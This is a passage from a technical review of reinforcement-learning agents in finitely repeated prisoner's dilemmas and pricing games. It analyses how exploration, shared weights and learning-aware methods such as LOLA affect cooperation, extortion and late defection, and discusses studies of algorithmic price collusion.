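Training on earlier rounds also affects what the agents do in the last round. Suppose two agents with this simple policy cooperate with the same high probability in every round and respond to any defection by defecting to the end. In round one, cooperating is worth 16 points more than defecting. The advantage falls by 2 points each round, to 2 points in round eight, zero in round nine and −2 in round ten. Through the shared weights, the first eight rounds together push the round-ten logit up by 96 units for every 4 units that round ten pushes it down. The agents would therefore at first become more cooperative in the last round, even though defecting there earns more points.

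A policy with a separate input for each round would show much less of this effect, and a recurrent network might fall in between. The example shows only that shared weights can either spread defection or hold it back. The outcome depends on how easily the network can learn to treat the last round differently.

### Exploration and mutation

The replicator equation also describes an idealised form of Q-learning. Suppose a learner chooses between actions through a softmax function of their estimated values, with a parameter T, called the temperature, that sets how random the choice is. This rule is known as Boltzmann exploration. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) gives an equation for its long-run behaviour that goes back to work by Karl Tuyls and colleagues. With two actions it becomes

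dp/dt = p(1 − p) [A − T ln(p/(1 − p))]

The part with A is the replicator equation. The part with T pushes p towards 0.5, more strongly the further p is from 0.5. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the first part as selection in a population or exploitation by a learner, and the second as mutation or exploration. As long as T stays above zero, neither action disappears. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) reports that two such learners always settle at a point where each keeps using both actions.

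Mistakes that lose more points become rare much faster under exploration than under mutation. If T is 0.5, a Boltzmann learner settles at a cooperation probability of about 12% when cooperating loses 1 point, and 1.8% when it loses 2. In the replicator-mutation equation, doubling the disadvantage of a rare strategy only halves its share. A population therefore keeps trying strategies that a Boltzmann learner would almost never try.

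The equation describes learners that ignore earlier rounds, so they cannot reciprocate. Schaefer (2023) notes this limitation in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. He simulated pairs of Q-learners that remember the previous round and explore at a constant rate in a game without a known end. A measure based on replicator dynamics predicted fairly well which payoffs would lead them to cooperate, but he leaves explaining why to future research.

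Many experimenters reduce exploration during training so that the agents' behaviour settles down. This can stop unraveling partway. Suppose an epsilon-greedy Q-learner picks a random action with probability 0.1 at first, and this probability shrinks by 0.1% after each episode. Half of the random picks are defections, so in any given round of the game, the learner can expect about 50 random defections over all of training. After 5,000 episodes, it can expect only about 0.3 more, however long training continues.

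Fifty trials may be enough for a learner to discover that defecting in round ten earns more. But defecting in an earlier round becomes worthwhile only after the partner has changed its behaviour in the following round. A learner that has stopped exploring may keep an outdated estimate of what defection earns, and the pair can then appear to have settled on S_7 or S_8. A researcher could test this by turning exploration back on and checking whether defection spreads again.

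Too little exploration can preserve cooperation even in a one-round game. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a game where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Pairs that began with high enough value estimates came to cooperate more than half the time if the exploration rate was below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.29 when b is twice c. Their cooperation rate approached 100% as exploration became rarer. Defection would still have earned each player more, but their value estimates were biased. Geng and colleagues call this state a pseudo-equilibrium, and it disappears when exploration rises above the threshold.

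### Small steps from constant defection

Mutation can produce a player with a complete new strategy, such as a Convincer. A gradient learner reaches such a strategy only through small changes that each raise its expected payoff. If both agents defect after every history, an agent that starts to cooperate more loses points, so gradient training keeps both defecting.

The learner can leave constant defection if its partner is a Follower. Cooperating in round one loses 1 point, but the Follower then cooperates in round two, when the learner can gain 4 by defecting. This gives the learner a reason to cooperate first, and once it does, it can gain more by waiting longer to defect. Small steps are enough to make these changes, although progress is slow at first because p starts close to zero.

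The Follower is learning too. In the first of these steps, it cooperates in round two and gets 0 points when it could have had 1, so it learns not to return cooperation. In a large population, a Follower that meets an exploiter is only one of many, but in a pair it is the learner's only partner. The recurring cooperation that Lindgren and Verendel found in populations therefore seems less likely in a pair of gradient learners, but this also depends on which of the two learns faster, which the payoffs above don't show.

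### Learners in pairs and in populations

Several simulations compare these settings directly, although most use games with no known last round. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) studied 1,000 gradient learners with the same payoffs as the ten-round example. Each learner's strategy consisted of a probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The game continued after each round with probability 0.9999, so it lasted 10,000 rounds on average.

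When the players stayed in fixed pairs, their average payoff ended close to 1 point per round, the payoff from mutual defection, though a few pairs learned to cooperate. When every player instead met a random member of the population before each update, average payoffs first fell, then rose to 3, the payoff from full cooperation, even though the players were just as selfish. Small groups with changing partners didn't reliably reach this result. Large populations still did well when players tried random changes to their strategies instead of following exact gradients.

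In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, all players update at the same time, and cooperation depends on differences in their learning rates. Each player has a probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated (reciprocity) and another of cooperating after the other player defected (forgiveness). Wolfe and Plotkin found that forgiveness collapses first in every population, and fast learners lose much of their reciprocity at the same time. Slow learners change less at this stage, and by the time they become unforgiving, the gradient reduces their forgiveness but barely affects their reciprocity. They therefore still tend to return cooperation, and the rest of the population later learns to cooperate with them.

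To check when the outcome is decided, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that started with varied rates still reached cooperation after switching to low, equal rates, and populations that started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied ones. Differences in learning rates thus matter because they preserve reciprocity early on. They also help a population recover from random disturbances to the cooperative state. Populations with varied rates returned to it in all 500 simulations, and those with equal rates never did.

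Like varied learning rates, small random errors in the updates led a population to cooperate, even when all its agents had equal learning rates. An isolated pair with the same kind of errors still ended in mutual defection. This weakens the argument that noise in sampled gradients would be enough to make two agents cooperate.

The condition for cooperation in this model closely resembles the condition for round nine. A player gains by cooperating if its opponent's probability of cooperating is higher after the player cooperates than after it defects by more than c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player. In round nine of the ten-round game, cooperating costs 2 points and the partner's cooperation in round ten is worth 4, so the required difference is again one half.

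However, reciprocity earns nothing in round ten, so the cooperative states in these simulations would not be stable if the players could count the rounds and knew which was last.

Different learning rates might still delay unraveling. Suppose 60% of a population learns slowly and still reciprocates in round ten, while everyone else already defects there. Cooperating in round nine then raises the chance that the partner cooperates in round ten by 60 percentage points, enough to make it worthwhile. Once the slow learners make up less than half of the population, or reciprocate too rarely, cooperating in round nine is no longer worthwhile. A pair has at most one slow learner, and that agent has its own strong incentive to defect in round nine.

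Russell, Leung and Turrini's policy-gradient model has a fixed number of rounds, but each agent cooperates with the same probability in every round. If agents always keep their partner for the episode, or always change partners, the population converges to defection. If a pair stays together only after both have cooperated, cooperation can increase, because cooperators spend more rounds with each other. This requires the agents' initial cooperation probabilities to differ enough, so variety within the population is again essential. Even then, the population doesn't reach full cooperation.

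Besides the learning rule, these studies differ in what a strategy can depend on, how long the game lasts and whom the agents play. Garrido-Merchán warns that a cooperation rate reflects the algorithm, the memory and the discount factor together. An agent with memory may cooperate more than one without it because it can reciprocate, even if both learn in the same way.

### Selection among learning rules

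Learning may also happen within each pair, while selection acts on the way agents learn. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* compares selfish learners with agents that follow a different rule. A selfish learner tries a small random change to its strategy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. An agent following the other rule tries to increase the pair's total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts, and to reduce the difference between their payoffs when they don't.

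Only about 6% of 100,000 simulated pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation when the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. If just one of the two used the alternative rule, most pairs cooperated. When both players began by always defecting, two selfish learners never stopped doing so. A learner that tried to increase the total payoff occasionally cooperated and then developed a conditional strategy, which made cooperation profitable for its selfish partner too.

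Which learning rule spreads depends on how quickly the rules evolve. If players change rules about as often as they change strategies, selection favours selfish learning, since a selfish learner can profit before its partner adapts. If rules change much more slowly, their success depends on the payoffs that pairs reach after learning, and the alternative rule can invade. A developer who chooses an agent's training method for its long-run results instead of its immediate gains is selecting a rule in a similar way.

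This game has no known last round either. In the ten-round game, a selfish partner that recognises round ten would still learn to defect there, whatever rule the other agent follows. The alternative rule might preserve cooperation in earlier rounds by continuing to reward it, but only if the agent following the rule still cooperates in round ten when its partner defects. That agent would then finish with 27 points to its partner's 32, so its concern for equal payoffs would discourage it from cooperating in that round.

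## Do reinforcement learning agents defect before the end?

In the short repeated dilemmas that researchers use most often, two naive learners usually end up defecting from the first round, so there is no cooperation to break down as the end approaches. Better evidence about late defection comes from a 20-round pricing game in which the agents can see which round it is. Two algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, but only one learned to cut them near the end.

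### Learners that never start to cooperate

Aghajohari and colleagues use a six-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Citing two earlier experiments, they report that a pair of naive learners ends up always defecting.

The last round can't explain this result, because these policies don't take the round number as input. Cooperation between two tit-for-tat players would be an equilibrium here, as in the ten-round game without that input.

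The learners fail to reach it because of how training starts. An untrained agent's moves barely depend on what its partner did, so defecting against it earns more in every round and brings no later penalty. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, defecting against a partner that chooses at random earns 1.5 points more per round than cooperating. Both agents become less cooperative before either has learned to reciprocate, and after that neither has a reason to start doing so. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the same difficulty in a dilemma of indefinite length, where cooperative equilibria exist but self-interested learners rarely converge to them.

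Some naive learners do cooperate. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of Q-learners on the same four payoffs as the six-round game, but with no known end and a discount factor of 0.95. Both agents learned to cooperate, and how soon they did so depended on how quickly they reduced their exploration. Zheng and colleagues report that in two-player dilemmas, the learning rate and the discount factor determine whether a pair reaches high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. Mutual defection is the usual result for simple policy-gradient learners, but other learners and settings can give different results.

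To study late defection, researchers need a game in which agents first learn to cooperate and can also tell when the end is near.

### A market that closes after 20 rounds

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) built a game of this kind, modelled on two airlines selling seats on the same route until departure. In each of 20 rounds, the sellers simultaneously set their prices, each choosing from 15 options. The cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, and some buy nothing. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply, and each seller starts with 8,800 units, or 440 per round. The agents observe the previous prices, the remaining stocks and the current round.

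A seller cooperates by charging a high price and defects by undercutting the other seller. The competitive price, where each seller maximises its own profit, is 1.693, and the price that maximises their joint profit, as a monopoly would, is 1.925. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. The table shows the row seller's profit in one round, calculated from the demand formula for sellers with stock to spare.

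| | Other charges 1.647 (lowest) | Other charges 1.693 | Other charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.647** | 288 | 312 | 411 |
| **Charge 1.693** | 278 | 302 | 410 |
| **Charge 1.925** | 193 | 217 | 337 |

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents with a deep Q-network (DQN) for 50,000 episodes each, and 100 pairs with PPO, the policy-gradient method introduced earlier, for 1,000 episodes each. A DQN is a Q-learner that estimates its values with a neural network and trains on samples of stored past experience. PPO changes the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can move them.

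To measure collusion, they first score each seller. They take the seller's profit above the competitive level in each round, divide it by the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, and average the result over the 20 rounds. Competitive profits give a score of 0, and monopoly profits give 1. The collusion index then combines the two sellers' scores, Δ₁ and Δ₂:

Δ = ((√Δ₁ + √Δ₂)/2)²

For negative scores, the index uses the root of the absolute value and keeps the minus sign. The square roots lower the index when one seller does much better than the other. Two sellers who each score 0.1 have an index of 0.1, but scores of 0 and 0.2 give only 0.05.

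Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. Perfect collusion would raise profits only about 12% above the competitive level, so if both sellers do equally well, these values correspond to profits about 5% above that level for PPO and 2 to 3% above it for DQN. The index is also an average over all 20 rounds, so it can't show whether the sellers competed at the end.

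### Competition first, collusion later

With both algorithms, the agents first learned to compete. Early in training they explored heavily, and a rival that sets prices at random can't reward a high price or punish a low one, so competing was the best response. As exploration fell, the two sellers' prices rose together and then levelled off.

Unraveling would lower collusion as training continued. In the main DQN experiment, longer training didn't raise collusion any further, but Friedrich and colleagues don't describe a later decline.

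Within an episode, DQN agents raised their prices gradually, then both cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had learned that nobody could punish a late price cut, but hadn't extended the lesson to earlier rounds. PPO agents started with high prices and slowly undercut each other, but returned to a collusive price by the end of the episode. So agents that can see which round it is don't always learn to defect late.

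The DQN result could mean that the agents learn to cooperate until near the end, or that training stopped before cooperation had fully unraveled. Friedrich and colleagues show behaviour within an episode only for agents that have finished training. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to record the round of the first price cut at many points during training. *SODE* (2026) applies this test to ten-round games, but with language-model agents.

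Friedrich and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents couldn't see the time. The index fell slightly, to 0.36 for PPO and 0.19 for DQN. It should have risen if seeing the time had been undermining collusion. But the agents could still infer the time from their falling stocks, so this is weak evidence about what they would do if they couldn't tell how much time was left.

### Weak punishment

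Colluding agents might keep their prices high because each would punish the other for undercutting. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues forced one agent in each trained pair to cut its price in round 1 or round 9, then let both continue as usual. In the DQN pairs, the rival cut its price only slightly, and the deviating agent soon returned to almost its earlier price. Over the whole episode, the deviating agent neither gained nor lost, while its rival lost about 0.2% of its profit.

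Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the agents maintain collusion through rewards and punishments. As further evidence, they mapped the DQN agents' preferred price after many combinations of earlier prices and found that the agents cut their prices whenever the rival had cut its own. This shows that the agents react to price cuts, but not that the reaction keeps prices high, since a punishment deters deviation only if it leaves the deviating agent worse off. PPO agents had the higher collusion index, yet they didn't seem to punish strongly either.

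The test also left out the final rounds, which matter most when the horizon is known. A price cut in round 9 leaves 11 rounds for punishment, while a cut in round 20 leaves none. The DQN agents' responses levelled off at a price of about 1.81. If both sellers charge that price and one drops to 1.647 in the last round, that seller earns 366 instead of 328, which is 12% more for the round but only about 0.6% more for the episode. In the ten-round dilemma, defecting in the last round raises the total from 30 points to 32, or about 7%. An agent that learns from noisy returns could easily miss the 0.6% gain.

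Incomplete learning is therefore a plausible explanation, but slow learning alone doesn't fit the results. If the agents colluded only because they hadn't had time to learn to undercut, a lower learning rate should have preserved more collusion, but it led to more competition. The agents still learned to compete early in training but were less likely to raise their prices together afterwards. Moderate increases in the learning rate made little difference, because agents that adapt faster to a rival also overreact to its random moves.

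Longer episodes led to more collusion with both algorithms. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the extra opportunities for punishment. But longer episodes also give the agents more situations to learn about, and the DQN agents' prices converged less reliably as the episodes grew longer. Incomplete learning could therefore explain the increase too.

When PPO trained on many parallel episodes at once, the agents soon learned to compete throughout the episode and never began to collude. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to noise, arguing that a batch of differing episodes makes it harder for an agent to work out its rival's policy. But averaging over more episodes normally makes a gradient estimate more accurate, so PPO may have competed because it could measure more precisely what undercutting earned. It also colluded more when it reused each batch of experience for more updates,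 possibly because it overfitted its policy to a few recent episodes. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that changing the training procedure can remove the collusion while the game stays the same.

### Is competition the only equilibrium?

Friedrich and colleagues argue that a finite pricing game has a unique Nash equilibrium, in which the sellers compete in every round. But their argument, which works backwards from the last round, shows at most that competition is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna showed that other Nash equilibria can exist if a rival can push a seller's profit below the competitive level.

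Collusion can be a Nash equilibrium in a version that Friedrich and colleagues ran without stock limits. The competitive price falls to 1.471, at which each seller earns about 222 per round. If they used the same formula to set the price range, the lowest price was about 1.38, and a seller facing that price can earn at most about 185. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price for 17 rounds and the competitive price for the last three, and each would respond to an early price cut by charging 1.38 until the end. A seller that undercuts in round 17 gains about 74 but then loses about 37 in each of the last three rounds, or 111 in total. Neither seller gains by undercutting, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame perfect, because a seller that carried out the threat would also reduce its own profit.

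The answer is different in the main experiment, where stocks are limited, because sellers there can't make the same kind of threat. Two of the 15 prices, 1.647 and 1.670, are below the competitive price of 1.693, but 1.693 is the competitive price only when stock is scarce. Two sellers who have charged the monopoly price for 19 rounds still have more than 1,800 units each, far more than they can sell in round 20. As the table shows, each then earns more at 1.647 than at 1.693, whichever of the three prices the other charges. Once collusion ends, both should therefore charge 1.647, and there is no lower price they could threaten to charge instead.

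A seller with stock to spare can guarantee itself at least 288 per round by charging 1.647, which is what it would earn anyway after collusion ended. The proof for the ten-round dilemma therefore applies here too, so charging either the monopoly price or the lower collusive price of about 1.81 until near the end is not a Nash equilibrium.

This means that sellers who keep colluding until late in the main experiment are missing a profitable price cut. It still doesn't show that the competitive equilibrium is unique. Friedrich and colleagues found the equilibrium numerically, and they acknowledge that limited stock rules out the standard uniqueness proofs.

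### Poor exploration or learned punishment?

Economists have debated a similar question about pricing agents in games without a known end. Abada and Lambin (2023) studied simple learning algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to battery operation. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration can produce this result even without sophisticated strategies. If an agent stops experimenting too early, it may settle on a high price before it has learned what undercutting would earn.

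Two other studies support this view. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reviews evidence that collusion arises because a standard Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. Its estimates for other actions can then remain out of date, as they did in the pseudo-equilibrium of Geng and colleagues. When the agents update their estimates for all actions at once, the collusion doesn't arise. In the simulations in *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones, although a working threat of punishment should have made this unprofitable.

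Most of this evidence comes from simple Q-learners, and later results with neural networks are more mixed. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that PPO and DQN agents can learn to charge high prices without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compares several algorithms in three kinds of market and attributes some of the results to poor exploration. In its experiments, algorithms that learn only from their current behaviour, such as PPO, colluded less than those that reuse older experience, such as DQN. Friedrich and colleagues found the reverse, so neither algorithm can be called more collusive in general.

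*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) provides stronger evidence for learned punishment. Across 100 training runs, pairs of DQN sellers ended with an average price 11.75% above the competitive level. When Banerjee lowered one seller's price by two steps on the price scale and held it there for five rounds, the other seller lowered its own price by about 0.7 steps. It also raised its price in response to price increases.

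Banerjee then trained new agents in a market that guaranteed some customers to a seller who made a large enough price cut. This protected the seller from part of the rival's punishment. The same cut, unprofitable in the original market, was now profitable, and the agents' prices ended only 6.23% above the competitive level. This is better evidence than watching agents react to a price cut, because weakening the punishment lowered the prices they learned to charge. However, the agents observed a summary of recent price movements that Banerjee had designed to make punishment easy to learn, so other agents may not learn it as readily.

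Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and its value and keeps the policy partly random so that it continues to explore. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the others, when a price cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, similar to the gains that players overlook in Radner's approximate equilibria. Better exploration can therefore produce a real threat of punishment, though in most simulations it didn't fully deter undercutting.

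None of these replies fully answers the exploration argument in a game with a known last round. Banerjee's and Frick's agents play without a known end, so punishment can make high prices an equilibrium. In Friedrich and colleagues' main experiment, even perfectly learned punishment couldn't stop a seller from cutting its price in round 20, the last round. Agents that collude to the end must have failed to find that price cut or to learn that it is profitable.

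The DQN agents' exploration schedule makes this plausible. In the last tenth of training (5,000 episodes), an agent picks a random price in about 2% of rounds. That gives about 90 random picks in any given round, or about six for each of the 15 prices. Whether a price cut in round 18 is profitable depends on how the rival currently responds in rounds 19 and 20. Six trials may not be enough to learn this, especially if the rival's behaviour is still changing.

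More exploration wouldn't necessarily bring unraveling, though, because agents that explore heavily tend to compete from the start. So a researcher would have to increase exploration only after the agents had learned to collude. The pairs in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment also trained with identical settings. Grondin and colleagues report that in pricing games, agents with different learning settings have more difficulty reaching an outcome in which both earn high profits.

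### Partner selection without a clock

The partner-selection study by Russell, Leung and Turrini does not test behavior with a known last round. Although every episode has a fixed length, the agents can't tell which round they are in, and each uses a single cooperation probability for the whole episode, so none of them can learn to defect only at the end.

Their two-round case shows why this matters. Mutual cooperation earns each agent b points and mutual defection earns c, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets b + c and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore always gains c points in the current round. Suppose that a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Cooperating in round one then makes it more likely that the agent keeps a cooperative partner for round two. Over the two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating is

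b × V − 2c

where V is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population, a measure of how much they differ. If all agents are equally cooperative, keeping a partner is no better than drawing a new one, and the advantage is −2c.

Staying together only after mutual defection gives the same advantage over two rounds, because a defector risks being stuck with another defector while a cooperator always gets a new partner. In Russell and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 agents split under either rule into one group that mostly cooperated and another that mostly defected. However, the temptation to defect was weak, since b was 3 and c was only 0.1. In other simulations, where every agent started with a cooperation probability of 0.5, a cooperative group formed only when the learning rate was high enough for random updates to make the agents differ.

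A clock would let agents learn a separate probability of cooperating for each round. In round two, cooperating loses c points and brings no later benefit, so every agent would gradually learn to defect. A partner who cooperated in round one would then be no more likely than anyone else to cooperate in round two, so keeping that partner would bring no benefit. The advantage of cooperating in round one would fall to −c, and the agents would learn to defect there too. In this model, cooperation therefore depends on the agents not knowing which round is the last.

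## Can agents that respond to each other's learning sustain cooperation?

If Ann defects on a cooperating Bob in round ten, she gains 2 points and the episode ends before he can respond. But agents in training often meet the same partner again, and by the next episode Bob's policy may have changed because of what she did. Training is therefore a longer game, in which the last round of one episode comes just before the first round of the next. A naive learner doesn't optimise over this longer game, because it updates its policy only to improve its return against its partner's current policy.

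An agent that planned across episodes could have a reason to cooperate in round ten. Suppose that Bob is a naive learner who always defects in that round. Ann always defects in round nine. If Bob cooperates in round nine, she cooperates in round ten with probability 0.3, and otherwise she defects. Bob can expect 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 points over the two rounds if he cooperates in round nine and 1 + 1 = 2 if he defects, so he learns to cooperate. Ann then averages 5.7 points over the same rounds. If she stopped cooperating in round ten, she would gain 0.3 points per episode at first, but Bob would learn to defect in round nine and her total would fall to 2.

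Ann's policy is a form of extortion, in which a player rewards cooperation just enough to make it the partner's best response and keeps most of the gain. A known last round doesn't prevent extortion as long as more episodes follow. A naive learner in Ann's place would give up the policy, because cooperating in round ten only loses points within a single episode.

### Anticipating one learning step

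Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method for training learning-aware agents, known as LOLA. Each agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive gradient step, and adjusts its own policy to improve the return it will get after that step. The update for agent 1 is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Here θ¹ are agent 1's policy parameters, V¹ and V² are the two agents' expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each agent's parameters. Agent 1 learns at rate δ and assumes agent 2 learns at rate η. The term δ ∇₁V¹ is the ordinary gradient step. LOLA adds the last term. In it, ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction of agent 2's learning, and ∇₂V¹ measures how agent 2's parameters affect agent 1's return.

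Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma with discounted payoffs. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperated. Estimating the gradients from sampled games gave noisier but similar results.

That game has no last round, but the formula also shows what LOLA might do in the ten-round game with a clock. Suppose that Ann and Bob almost always cooperate, that both defect in round ten if either defected in round nine, and that earlier rounds don't affect how they play the last two. Suppose also that the parameters are the cooperation probabilities themselves. The ordinary gradient on Ann's probability of cooperating in round ten is −2. LOLA adds 15η, because her cooperation in round ten raises Bob's payoff from cooperating in round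 nine by 3 points, and his cooperation in round nine is worth 5 points to her over the two rounds. It also subtracts 3η, because Bob gains more in round ten by defecting on a cooperator than on a defector. Ann therefore keeps cooperating if −2 + 12η is positive, which means η must be above one sixth. A lower value would be enough if defections before round nine also led to defection in round ten.

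With a softmax policy, this protection almost disappears when the partner nearly always cooperates, because a single gradient step then barely changes the partner's behavior. If Bob cooperates with probability 0.99 in rounds nine and ten, and Ann does so in round ten, the formula requires η to exceed about 1,700 for the protection to hold. If all three probabilities are one half, a value of about 0.9 is enough. So a LOLA agent with a clock might start to defect in round ten once cooperation is well established, then cooperate there again as its partner became less reliable. Whether training would follow this course is an open question.

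LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as arrogant, because each agent tries to shape the other's learning without accounting for the other doing the same.

### Training against a best response

A partner that keeps learning for many steps may exploit an agent that anticipates only a few of them. Aghajohari and colleagues found this weakness when they tested agents trained with the method from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a refinement of LOLA, in the Coin Game. In this game, two players on a small grid can take their own coins or each other's. An opponent that searched for its best response earned more by sometimes taking the agent's coins than it would have by always cooperating.

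Their alternative, Best Response Shaping, trains an agent against an opponent that approximates the best response to the agent's current policy. In their six-round prisoner's dilemma, the opponent samples the agent's replies to every sequence of moves it could make, then chooses the sequence that earns it the most. The agent learns from its own return under that sequence. Its update covers all the sampled replies, including those to sequences the opponent rejected, because they also influenced the opponent's choice. Training can therefore correct the agent's behaviour in situations that actual play doesn't reach, which ordinary gradient training leaves almost unchanged.

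Across ten training runs, the agents learned tit-for-tat when Aghajohari and colleagues added a period of self-play to each update. Without self-play, they learned to defect in the first round and then copy the opponent's previous move, because this policy earns more than tit-for-tat against the opponent. The opponent can search to the end of the game, so against either policy it does best to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth. This leaves a tit-for-tat agent with −8 and an agent that defects first with −7. Mutual defection for all six rounds would leave each player with −12.

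Self-play removes this advantage because both players use the policy being trained, and if that policy starts by defecting, the two never cooperate. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, this kind of self-play is equivalent to training both players to increase their combined return. The agents therefore learn to cooperate on the first move partly because their rewards are shared, not only because each pursues its own.

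These agents have no clock, so they can't treat the sixth round differently. An agent with a clock could cooperate for five rounds and then defect, but the best-responding opponent would answer by defecting in round five. The agent would then earn −9, less than it gets from tit-for-tat. So even an agent with a clock could prefer to cooperate in the last round, although the opponent would exploit it there. This doesn't contradict the proof that every Nash equilibrium consists of defection, which holds the opponent's strategy fixed when the agent changes its own. In Best Response Shaping, the opponent's strategy changes too.

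### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

LOLA agents look one learning step ahead, but an agent can also learn from a whole series of episodes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues train learning-aware agents to maximise their total return over a sequence of episodes, while their naive partners update after each episode. The learning-aware agents remember the entire sequence, but their partners remember only the current episode.

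Each naive partner averages its update over a batch of 16 parallel games, so a single move by the learning-aware agent has only a small effect on what the partner learns. The training method accounts for this by crediting each move with the later returns from all 16 games and giving the current episode's return correspondingly less weight. When Meulemans and colleagues used an earlier method without this adjustment, the same networks ended in mutual defection.

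Against naive learners, the agents learned policies close to the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One such strategy, for a game with the payoffs of the ten-round example but no last round, never cooperates after its partner defects. It cooperates with probability 9/13 after both players cooperate, and 7/13 after it defects and its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns about 1.91 points per round against this strategy, compared with 1 point if it always defects. The extorter earns about 3.73 points, so its gain over the 1 point from mutual defection is three times its partner's.

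If two extorters both follow the strategy above, they will eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. Each could earn more by cooperating, because the other's policy rewards cooperation, so ordinary gradient updates make both policies more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that learning-aware agents extort naive learners, and that this extortion turns into cooperation when the agents meet each other.

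This process requires both kinds of partner. Naive learners give an agent a reason to abandon constant defection, because the agent can teach them to cooperate. Learning-aware partners then give it a reason to become less extortionate. In simulations of the endless game, groups with both kinds of partner learned to cooperate, even when they started out cooperating only 1% of the time. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

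This also helps explain LOLA's success. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy, so after one or a few simulated steps the learner still resembles the real partner. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead. When they looked 20 steps ahead, the simulated learner had moved far from the real partner, and both agents learned to extort and earned little. Adding the ordinary gradient against the current partner improved their returns.

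The experiment with recurrent networks is closer to a game with a known last round. Each sequence consisted of 20 episodes of ten rounds, and three quarters of the partners were naive learners. Across five training runs, the learning-aware agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they had. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the learning-aware agents didn't cooperate with each other.

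These agents had enough information to count the rounds, since their networks had memory and every episode began with the same distinctive observation. But a learning-aware agent also remembers earlier episodes, so it can respond to a defection in round ten by defecting at the start of the next episode. Two such agents are in effect playing a 200-round game, in which round ten of an episode is the last round only in the twentieth episode. Their cooperation is therefore evidence about long games with a distant end, not about games that end after ten rounds.

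### Learning about the partner within an episode

Weis and colleagues showed in February 2026 that agents can learn to cooperate without explicitly modelling each other's learning. Each of their agents is a naive learner that maximises its return in a single 100-round episode. But its recurrent network takes the episode's history as input, so the agent can adapt to a partner during play without changing its weights.

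Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policies had random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent received no label for the kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that also learns to estimate future returns, and with predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict how a game will continue. In the second method, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds before each move and shifts its choice slightly towards the action with the better simulated return. The researchers then retrain the network on the resulting games and repeat the process. Across ten training runs, agents trained with either method came to cooperate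 with each other.

Each of two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agent whether its partner was a learning agent and, if not, gave it the partner's fixed policy, so it had no need to identify its partner during play. In the other, they removed the partners with fixed policies, so each agent trained only against another learner. For predictive policy improvement, this second change also replaced the games used to prepare the network before training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mix of partners. A2C agents, which have no such preparation, also ended up defecting.

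To explain these results, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. An agent that trained only against fixed policies learned to identify each partner and settle on a good response within the episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adapted. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. This last stage was less reliable with A2C, where some of the five pairs later went back to defecting.

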